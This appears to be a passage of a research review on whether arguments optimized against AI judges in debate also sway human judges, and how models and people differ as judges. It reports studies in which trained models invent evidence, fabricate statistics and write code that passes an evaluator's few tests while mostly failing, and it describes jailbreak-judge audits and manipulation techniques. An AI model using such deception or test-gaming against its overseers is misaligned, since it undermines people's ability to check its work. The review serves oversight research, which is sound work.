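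People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new vocabulary, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Random noise can weaken an association but is unlikely to reverse it in this way. A search guided by these models would therefore tend to keep some replies that people find less persuasive. It would do better with length and links, which worked on both people and models. The formatting result is not good evidence of a difference between people and models, because the two estimates are almost the same and the human one narrowly missed significance.

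Models also seemed less receptive to emotion and more receptive to claims of credibility. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average. This difference is uncertain because it rests on about 60 replies, or 1% of the total. Replies that combined emotion with claims of expertise or personal experience persuaded people 43% of the time and models 49% of the time.

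The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted many replies when playing the poster, and as an observer it wrongly rejected about as many. Its answers under the two sets of instructions agreed only 41% of the time. The observer role also brought most models' preferences closer to people's. Changing the prompt could therefore make the same model a better or worse stand-in for people.

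### Agreement on attacked outputs

The studies discussed so far used ordinary arguments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well model judges agree with people on outputs produced under attack, though outside debate. Safety researchers often use model judges to decide whether an AI system has complied with a harmful request, and earlier tests had found that these judges agreed well with people. For this study, people labeled 6,642 of the replies that four AI models gave to 100 harmful requests, which were made both plainly and using four attack methods.

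On a sample of 2,746 replies, half of them labeled harmful by humans, many of the four judges' results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but disagreed with the human labels.

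The audit's sampling method partly explains this result. People labelled only the replies that another model judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they considered 1,437 of these (about 22%) harmful. The sample therefore contained many of StrongREJECT's mistakes and left out most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would have classified correctly.

The attacks may not have caused the low agreement. Some judges did just as badly on replies to plain requests, and one labelled only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to such requests correctly. Most of the attacks targeted the AI model producing the reply, and only some used a judge's scores to choose or improve their attempts. The human labels also counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the information was wrong, so judges that used a different standard would have disagreed for that reason.

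Even so, keeping only the items one judge accepts is similar to best-of-n selection. The audit is good evidence that agreement measured on a general sample can disappear on items selected by a judge. It is weaker evidence of how people and models would respond to arguments written to persuade them.

### Giving the model a human profile

One way to make a model judge more like a human is to describe a person and ask the model to judge as that person would. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. This raised its accuracy in debates from 69.8% to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the profile, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

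With a profile, the model judged better but did not match people more closely. Its agreement with them in debates was 66.1%, compared with 67.9% without one. By the same calculation as before, the share of debates in which both were wrong fell from about 14% to 9%, which makes the model less useful for finding out what mistakes people make.

Profiles worked better in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debate, they raised agreement slightly when the model imitated people who held mainstream views, from 65.5% to 67.2%, but lowered it when the model imitated sceptics, from 70.4% to 64.8%.

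The experiment in which debaters knew the judge's profile comes closest to testing a judge under attack, since they could tailor their arguments to that profile. The judge's accuracy didn't fall. But both debaters had the profile, so any advantage could have cancelled out, and neither searched for the arguments that worked best.

### Fitting the model to human decisions

A profile describes who the judge is without specifying how that person weighs evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead gave models equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people change their beliefs. One of these, Grether's model, can be written for a criminal trial as

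odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. When α and β are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. A β below 1 means a person underreacts to evidence, and an α below 1 means they give too little weight to what they knew before.

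Suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence that is eight times more likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives odds of 2, or a 67% chance of guilt. With β = 0.5, the chance is 41%, and with α = 0.5 it is 80%. Jurors with the same information could therefore reach different verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. They estimated α and β from the real verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put these values into the prompt. With stronger models, this prompt matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than a prompt with a profile. Smaller models had trouble following the equations. Reinforcement learning reduced their error by 26.5%, but the error was measured against the belief the equation predicted, so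 the reduction doesn't show that they became more like people.

Two numbers, α and β, can describe how strongly a person reacts to evidence, but the method still relies on the language model to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. If an optimized argument makes weak evidence look strong to the model, the right values of α and β won't correct the mistake. People may misjudge different evidence, which the equation can't represent.

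Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders against these simulated decision-makers. Persuaders trained on several kinds changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on ones following Bayes' rule, and the advantage held when they had to persuade GPT-5-mini. They learned to stress causal links and answer likely objections, tactics that might also work on people. The experiment didn't include human judges, so it can't show whether optimizing against a more human-like model produces arguments more persuasive to humans.

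## Whether weaknesses found in model judges carry over to people

Some weaknesses carry over from model judges to people. In several experiments, researchers selected or optimized text to convince a model and found that it also swayed people. But the text might have persuaded people without the model's selection, and researchers have rarely measured how much that selection contributed.

### The argument for transfer

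The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A search finds arguments that fool the model judge.
2. Some of these arguments work through features that also sway people.
3. Choosing arguments by the model's score therefore raises the chance of fooling people.

The first premise has ample support from best-of-n sampling, gradient-guided attacks and training. The second is harder to test without human judges. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) at least show which features a search exploits in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in Old Bailey trials, with a larger model as the juror. When the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, the smallest prosecutor raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Invented evidence rose from about one item per trial to more than six.

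Wei and colleagues also measured which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with the largest changes in belief across 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the difficulty of each case. Misrepresentation, coercive language and false information ranked near the top, but logical argument and anchoring on an early piece of information were also associated with larger changes. A person who couldn't check the trial record would have little defence against invented evidence. Other learned habits, such as telling the juror "I urge you to update your belief", look less likely to transfer to people. Only models served as jurors, so the experiment makes the second premise plausible but doesn't confirm it.

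The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose a debater writes 100 arguments for a false answer. Five contain an invented statistic that sways both people and the model, and another five contain a phrase that sways the model even more but has no effect on people. The search picks an argument with the phrase. An argument chosen at random would have had a 5% chance of containing the statistic, so the search makes the attack on people slightly weaker than a random choice would.

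The conclusion also requires that, among the arguments available for one side, those the model scores higher tend to convince more people.

### How much selection could gain

That condition is a claim about correlation, so its consequences can be calculated. Let M be the model's score for an argument and H its pull on people, meaning the share of people it would convince. Measure both in standard deviations from the average argument for that side. If M and H are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an argument with score M has an expected pull of ρM. The best of n arguments by model score therefore gains, on average,

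gain on people = ρ × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected highest value in n draws from a bell curve. The table uses a weak correlation of 0.2. To turn standard deviations into verdicts, it assumes that the average argument convinces 50% of people and that one standard deviation is 8 percentage points, which is an invented figure. The last column gives the number of people who would have to read the selected arguments, and the number who would have to read random ones, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

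| Search | Gain on the model | Gain on people | Extra people convinced | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.54 SD | 0.31 SD | 2.5 points | 6,500 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 SD | 0.50 SD | 4.0 points | 2,400 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 0.65 SD | 5.2 points | 1,500 |

Even a poor stand-in judge therefore gives an attacker some advantage, though an experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss it.

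The correlation has to hold among arguments for the same side of the same question. This can matter a lot, since in Landesberg's chatbot experiment GPT-5's agreement with reference labels was much weaker within a prompt than across prompts. A model and a person may also agree because both can recognise a correct answer, which doesn't help an attacker defending a false one.

Measuring ρ takes many verdicts on each argument, because one person's yes or no is a noisy sign of how many people the argument would convince. With the figures above, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only about 0.03 if each argument had one verdict.

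### Why a longer search can transfer worse

The calculation assumes that both scores follow bell curves, which leaves out extreme quirks in the model. Suppose instead that 1% of the candidate arguments contain text that raises the model's score enormously but has no effect on people's scores, and that these boosts vary so much in size that the argument with the largest one always wins. Among the other 99% of arguments, the model's scores still have a correlation of 0.2 with people's.

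A search over ten arguments usually finds none that exploit a weakness specific to the model judge, so it works almost as well as it would without that weakness. A search over a thousand almost certainly finds several and picks the one whose score the weakness raises most, which is only average at convincing people.

| Search | Chance of meeting no such text | Gain on people | Gain without the quirk |
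|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 90% | 0.28 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Best of 100 | 37% | 0.18 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Best of 1,000 | under 0.01% | about 0 | 0.65 SD |

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its rare values can be extremely large. If the errors that a model judge doesn't share with people are heavy-tailed, more search keeps raising the score the model gives, while the gain in persuading people disappears. The highest-scoring argument may then be a poor one to test on people.

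Researchers can reduce the problem by discarding attacks that work only on models before they select arguments. They can also average the scores of several unrelated models, so that one model's quirks count for less, or test the top twenty arguments rather than only the first.

### Sentences that convinced a model, shown to people

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) was an early, direct test of whether text chosen to persuade a model judge also persuades people. It used RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams with four possible answers to each question. The judge was BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained to answer the questions. For each answer, right or wrong, a search tried every sentence in the passage and kept the one that most increased BERT's confidence in that answer. People then answered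 the question after reading only that sentence.

| What people read | Chose the right answer when the sentence supported it | Chose a wrong answer when the sentence supported it |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence chosen by searching the larger BERT judge | 71.0% | 29.9% |
| Sentence chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Sentences picked by the model misled people about as well as sentences that other people had picked to mislead them. On a second set of questions, about everyday dialogues, the model's sentences persuaded people of a wrong answer 38.7% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the human-picked ones.

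Perez and colleagues didn't show anyone a random sentence, so part of the increase may come from reading any sentence at all. But the choice of judge also mattered. When a much cruder judge based on word similarity chose the sentences for the dialogues, people picked the wrong answer those sentences supported 24.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% when they saw no sentence.

The experiment also hints at the heavy-tail problem. In one version, Perez and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the smaller BERT judge would respond to each sentence, instead of searching the judge directly. On RACE, the sentences chosen this way persuaded people of wrong answers 31.1% of the time and right ones 74.6%, compared with 28.4% and 68.4% for direct search. They suggest that direct search sometimes found sentences that affected the judge for reasons that didn't apply to people, and that a second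 model has trouble predicting such quirks. The difference is small, and it didn't appear on the dialogues.

The conditions here made weaknesses in model judges more likely to carry over to people, because the agents could only quote sentences from a passage about 18 sentences long, which left little room for strange text. Agents in a real debate can write whatever the rules allow.

People who saw the larger judge's chosen sentences for all the answers together answered 72.4% of the RACE questions correctly, compared with 52.5% with no text and 82.3% with the full passage. The evidence helped them even though both sides had optimized it. On the dialogues, however, people answered 75.0% of the questions correctly with the larger judge's choices and 79.1% with sentences picked only for their similarity to the question.

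### Detective debates screened by models

Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, ran the closest test so far on actual debates. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and people judged the debate without reading the story. The team made 68 debates from four stories. Four were ordinary, and in the other 64 one debater used a rhetorical technique: anchoring on an opening fact, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length.

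Six models then judged every debate. The team kept a manipulated debate if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise, they rewrote it. The analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate.

The techniques shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the opponent did, and the shift is half that difference. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people judged each technique.

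People rarely noticed the manipulation. About 55% of those who judged a manipulated debate reported some bias in it, but so did 49% of those who judged an ordinary one. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Being familiar with the technique did not protect people from it.

These results show that people are susceptible to some arguments that also swayed a model. No group judged manipulated debates that models hadn't screened, so the results can't show what the screening added. Jargon and fallacies may sway people just as much without it.

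The screening was also lenient, since a technique needed to change only one verdict in six tries. If the screening kept the better half of the candidates, their average model score would be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.2, their average effect on people would be 0.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.3 points under the earlier assumption. Most of the 8.6 points would then come from the techniques themselves rather than from the screening.

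Liu and colleagues planned to compare human and model judges but dropped the comparison and did not analyse the data. The right-hand column below comes from counting the models' verdicts, all of which are listed in their appendix.

| | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the first speaker, ordinary debate | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Chose the first speaker, who used a technique | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Chose the first speaker, whose opponent used one | 49.7% | 14.6% |
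| Shift towards the manipulated side | 8.6 points | 25 points |

The models look three times as easy to manipulate as people, largely because of how the debates were screened. A debate passed only if it moved at least one in six models, so the shift among the models had to be at least 17 percentage points. A fair comparison would need models that took no part in the screening.

The ordinary debates show a clearer difference between people and models, because nobody selected these debates for their effect on models. People mostly chose the first speaker, while the models mostly chose the second. The models gave only 24 verdicts on these debates, covering four stories, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

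In the table, using a technique gained the second speaker about 21 points compared with ordinary debates, but gained the first speaker nothing. People seem to prefer the first speaker, who may therefore have already won over most of those who could be persuaded without a technique. Chance may also have played a part, since only 72 people judged the ordinary debates.

Liu and colleagues report that people found the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each story was judged in only one order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair and 51% and 29% on the second. The second pair may have been harder. Having people judge each story in both orders would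 separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

People judged correctly about 51% of the time in both manipulated and ordinary debates, because the guilty suspect's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser used the techniques equally often. The two debaters never both used a technique in the same debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects cancel when both do.

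### Debates in which both sides searched

In their main test with people, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo choose each of the debaters' arguments from 16 candidates. Human judges were 88% accurate with these debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Optimized debaters therefore helped people find the correct answer, at least when the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations.

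The finding that accuracy rises with more persuasive debaters comes mainly from model judges. The human experiments don't establish that optimizing the debaters helped. Accuracy in those experiments stayed between 86% and 92% across set-ups that ranged from no selection to best-of-16. Each experiment used different questions and often a different prompt or word limit, so a change of a few points in either direction would be hard to detect.

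Another experiment used human judges to test three debaters that model judges had already rated. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an Elo rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 had −60. As consultants, the two lower-rated models were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo, so the model judges' top-rated debater was also the most persuasive to people. People were also less accurate when judging debates between copies of the weaker models.

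Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 got very similar results with people, even though the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Because the three debaters are different models, the comparison can't separate the effect of persuasive style from that of general ability.

The mistakes human judges made give some idea of whether the debater arguing for the false answer had found a weakness. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong verdict. They attributed 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, 25% to an inattentive judge, 5% to misleading intuitions and 2% to faulty logic. Most of these mistakes seem to reflect a weak case for the truth more than a clever case for the false answer, although a reader who knows the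 right answer may more easily notice what the honest debater left out.

Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, where no opponent replies, compared with 12% of debates. Their errors in consultancies usually occurred because a consultant defending a false answer quoted selectively and the judge couldn't draw out the passage that would have disproved it. An argument optimized to mislead a model judge may therefore often mislead people who read it alone, but rarely those who also read an opponent's reply.

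### Scorers built to imitate people

The largest effects on people come from optimizing against scorers designed to resemble human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model against a reward model that predicts human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models this way and then asked people to check the answers, with no opponent to dispute them. In one version, the reward model had been trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues.

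People had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and scorer | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, scorer trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
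| Stories, scorer trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scorer based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and the evidence they invented became more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

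Wen and colleagues scored programs with a simple imitation of how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three easy tests per program, so the scorer rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluator's tests were not used in training, so the trick the model had learned against the imitation also worked on a real person.

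The scorer's verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. If the correlation were also 0.59 among wrong programs for the same problem, the earlier formula would give a gain of 0.9 standard deviations for best-of-10, three times the gain at a correlation of 0.2. The correlation among wrong programs is probably lower, because some of the overall agreement may come from people and the scorer both recognising programs that work.

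Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs produced much of this result. They say the bugs kept the model from learning to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward only through persuasion. They reran one version of the experiment, which used stories and the general scorer. The misleading behaviour disappeared when they used a newer model and made some minor fixes. When they also repaired the main bugs, the model appeared to become much more accurate. They found, too, that the training set-up cut off about 35% of the programming prompts. They call their evidence "not comprehensive" because they didn't rerun the other versions.

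The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people more than it weakens the evidence on transfer. Whatever went wrong in training, it produced text that scored well with an imitation of human judgement, and real people then accepted more wrong answers. A debater assigned a false answer is in a similar position to a model trained with these bugs, because neither can earn more reward by being right.

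*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of transfer in conversations about politics. In one method, a reward model was trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several replies and the reward model chose one. Across the project's nearly 77,000 participants, training methods of this kind made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate. The conversations were one-sided and about matters of political opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent or checkable evidence would have limited the effect.

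These two experiments are the best evidence that optimizing text against a machine scorer can make it more persuasive to people. Both used scorers built from human behaviour rather than a general language model only prompted to judge. Such scorers are more likely to share people's weaknesses, so the results are most relevant to debates judged by a model trained on human verdicts.

### The missing experiment

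The experiments so far leave a gap in the evidence about debate.

| Experiment | Scorer not built to imitate people | Unselected text for comparison | An opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Yes | No | In one test |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Only with other questions | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

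None of them had people judge both selected and unselected arguments on the same debate questions. An experiment that did so could use three versions of a debater's argument:

- an unoptimized argument, drawn at random from everything the debater wrote for that side;
- an optimized argument, which is the readable one from the same pool that the model judge scored highest;
- a model-only argument, which is a random draw with added text that raises the model's score just as much but gives a person no reason to change a verdict.

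Each version would be used against an ordinary opponent, on the true side in some debates and the false side in others, which makes six groups of human judges. The difference between the optimized and unoptimized groups would measure the effect of selection. If people respond to optimized arguments but not to model-only ones, the search has found features that people and models share. If they respond to both, the cause may be something simpler, such as length or novelty.

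Image changes computed from a neural network's gradients can also affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool several image-recognition networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs. As a control, the researchers added the same alterations upside down. This had less effect, so the mistakes didn't come only from a loss of image quality. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time and still found a small influence in the direction the networks predicted. But judging a picture, especially at a glance, is very different from judging a debate with time to think.

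The experiment needs about 520 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 58.6%, the shift that Liu and colleagues found. Six groups would take 3,120 people and cost about $14,000 at $4.50 per person. That may be too few people, because the 8.6-point rise is the whole effect of using a technique, whereas this experiment measures only what selection adds. If selection adds 5.2 points, as in the best-of-1,000 calculation, each group needs about 1,500 people and the cost rises to about $40,000.

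The number of different arguments also matters, because some arguments are more convincing than others even within the same group. If 520 people read only ten arguments in total, luck in the choice of those ten could easily hide the effect or create a false one. Under the earlier assumption of an 8-point spread, adding readers could not fix this, because the choice of arguments alone would give the difference between two groups a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the total must be no more than about 3.1. With about 115 arguments and five readers for each, about 570 people would be enough. The two speakers should also swap places on every question, so that order and difficulty don't get mixed up.

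The most important question for debate as a training method is whether selection helps the false side more than the true one. Detecting a difference of 8.6 points between the two gains takes about twice as many people per group as detecting a single gain of that size, because the estimate combines the noise of four groups instead of two. Training also optimizes both debaters at once, so the experiment should include debates in which both sides use their best arguments, and check whether people still find the right answer as often as in ordinary debates.

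## Whether resistance found in model judges carries over to people

Even if a search finds no argument that fools a model judge, the arguments it tried may still fool people, as may others it never tried. The model's resistance carries over only if the reason for it also applies to people, as when a critic points out a mistake that anyone could check. A defence that corrects a quirk of the model does not protect people, and people also have weaknesses that tests on models can miss.

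### Why resistance is the harder inference

One successful argument is enough to show that a judge has a weakness, but showing that a judge is resistant would require ruling out every argument the rules allow, and a search tries only some of them.

Researchers can learn about a human weakness from a model judge only if some of the arguments that fool the model also fool people. To conclude that people are safe because the model is, they need every argument that fools people to fool the model too.

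Suppose a debater has 10,000 possible arguments for a false answer. Fifty fool the model and fifty fool people, including ten that fool both. A search that finds all the model's failures also gives researchers those ten arguments that work on people. If developers then retrain the model until nothing fools it, all fifty arguments that worked on people still do, because retraining the model doesn't change the people.

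An attack that fails against a model judge may still work on a person. The human judges of Khan and colleagues were more accurate than the models, but a more accurate judge can still make mistakes that a less accurate one doesn't. In the ordinary detective debates of Liu and colleagues, for instance, the models mostly chose the second speaker and people mostly chose the first, so a developer who tested only the models would have corrected for the wrong bias.

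Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debater with similar architectures and training data. They warn that people overseeing a far more capable AI system may fail in qualitatively different ways.

### Defences that work through the content of a debate

The best argument that resistance carries over to people is that some defences give the judge a reason rather than changing how it processes text. In the factory problem described earlier, a critic could point out that the program returns a cost of 10 when three cheap machines would do the job for 3. Anyone who follows the sum can see that the program is wrong. If criticism of this kind protects a model judge, it should also protect a person who can check it.

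A model may also reject a wrong answer only because the critic told it to. *When does debate help a weak judge* compared debate with consultancy for five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, by about 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated criticism as something to verify rather than accept on the critic's authority.

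A judge that trusts the critic will look resistant as long as the critic is right. Researchers can detect this by including false criticisms of correct answers, which a judge that checks the criticisms should reject. Only resistance that passes this test is a good candidate for transfer to people, and people would also have to check the criticisms.

Some direct evidence suggests that having an opponent in the debate protects people from being misled. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found that 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate. Judges with sceptical views showed similar patterns under both protocols, so the protection may depend on what a person believed beforehand.

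Every detective debate included rebuttals, and the rhetorical techniques still moved people's verdicts. This is weaker evidence against rebuttals than it seems, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opponent's speeches from the ordinary debate. The opponent never responded to the added jargon or fallacies, which a critic who had read the manipulated speech might have exposed.

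The table sorts defences by whether their benefit depends on the debate's content or on how a model reads it.

| Defence | How it helps a model judge | Likely value for people |
|---|---|---|
| Critic identifies a specific error | Gives the judge something to check | Good, if they can check it |
| Rebuttal round | Can expose false criticism | Possible, but adds reading |
| Judge solves the problem first | Stops the proposed answer from guiding the solution | Good only for people who can solve it |
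| Word limit | Limits the effect of a preference for length | Uncertain |
| Judging in both orders | Cancels a preference for one position | Needs separate people for each order |
| Rewritten instructions | Change how the model responds to the text | Unknown without a human test |
| Filter for odd strings | Removes text that affects only models | None |

It is unclear whether the word limit carries over to people, who may also favor longer arguments but for different reasons. Extra length may have swayed people in the detective debates, though that result could be due to chance. A limit also saves people's attention, which is why Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A length that works for a model could be too long for a tired reader, or too short to explain a subtle flaw to someone outside the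 field.

Researchers who combine several defences need to measure each one's contribution. Suppose attacks succeed against a model 60% of the time, a filter for odd strings reduces this to 30%, and adding a critic reduces it to 20%. The success rate has fallen by 40 percentage points, but only the critic's 10 points come from a defence that could also help people.

### Weaknesses that take another form in people

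People often come to a debate with beliefs they have held for years, and telling a model to hold the same beliefs may not reproduce this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* acknowledges that its model judge probably reproduces human judgement poorly on subjective questions, where prior beliefs matter most. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more accuracy from debate than confident people did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

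Fatigue is another difference. A person's attention fades over many debates, while a model judge can start each one with no memory of the earlier ones. UK AISI notes that people find it hard to stay attentive when they are looking for rare failures and almost everything they review is fine. A debater that is usually honest would create these conditions.

Experiments tend to leave out the least attentive judges. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words per minute. They also made everyone wait before moving to the next speech. These precautions make sense when studying arguments, but the results describe people reading one debate under supervision, not people working through a long queue.

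Models respond to something like social pressure. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Human groups were about as accurate after discussion (62.2%) as before it (63.0%), although individual judges could have changed their answers in both directions. A panel of models also leaves out some kinds of pressure, such as a judge's reluctance to contradict a manager.

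### When research makes people trust a wrong answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested giving people more time and outside sources as a possible remedy, in a setting close to consultancy. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

They began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. That suggested people could tell when a model was wrong by questioning it. But on the questions testing factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

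Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, guesses the others from four options, and uses a model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone would score 55%, and the two together would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. The combined score is higher than either score alone, even though the person never noticed a mistake by the model. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the combined score falls to the model's 70%.

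The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was absent on questions about long stories, where people had only five minutes and could rarely have known the answer beforehand. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone answered 75% of two-option questions correctly. People who talked to it scored 69%. Those who also saw a short argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

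In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

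| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |
| Research without GPT-4's guidance | 74% |
| Research with GPT-4's guidance | 73% |

The two groups did not differ significantly. People who spent around 16 hours each on research gave no better answers than they would have by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

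Many of the participants treated a failure to find contradictory information as support for GPT-4's answer. This is partly reasonable. If a model is right 75% of the time, and research would expose one in five wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one, finding no contradiction should raise confidence from 75% to 79%, so a rise in confidence does not by itself prove bias. But people may overestimate how likely their research was to expose an error. Domain experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

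Having a judge answer first worked well for some of Zhou's models, but the experiment also shows why it may not protect people. Participants gave their own estimates before seeing GPT-4's answer, but on average these were equivalent to giving the correct option only about a 54% chance. People who know so little have almost nothing to compare the model's answer with.

No critic argued against GPT-4, and Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested, but the same bias could enter a debate if the judge knows which answer the AI system originally gave. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so a system's usual competence can be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Testing a model judge that reads only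 the transcript, and knows nothing of the system's record, would not show how much the system's reputation affects people.

### What a run of correct human verdicts can establish

Trials with people can put an upper limit on how often an argument fools them. Suppose each trial has the same independent probability p of failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

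(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a result like this would occur less than 5% of the time.

Human judges would seldom get through 300 trials without an error. People were wrong in 12% of the main debates run by Khan and colleagues. At that rate, 300 trials would produce about 36 errors, and the upper limit on the error rate would be roughly 15%. The trials also need to vary the arguments, not just the people. If 300 people read the same ten arguments and none is fooled, those ten look safe, but up to about 26% of the debater's other arguments could still fool people.

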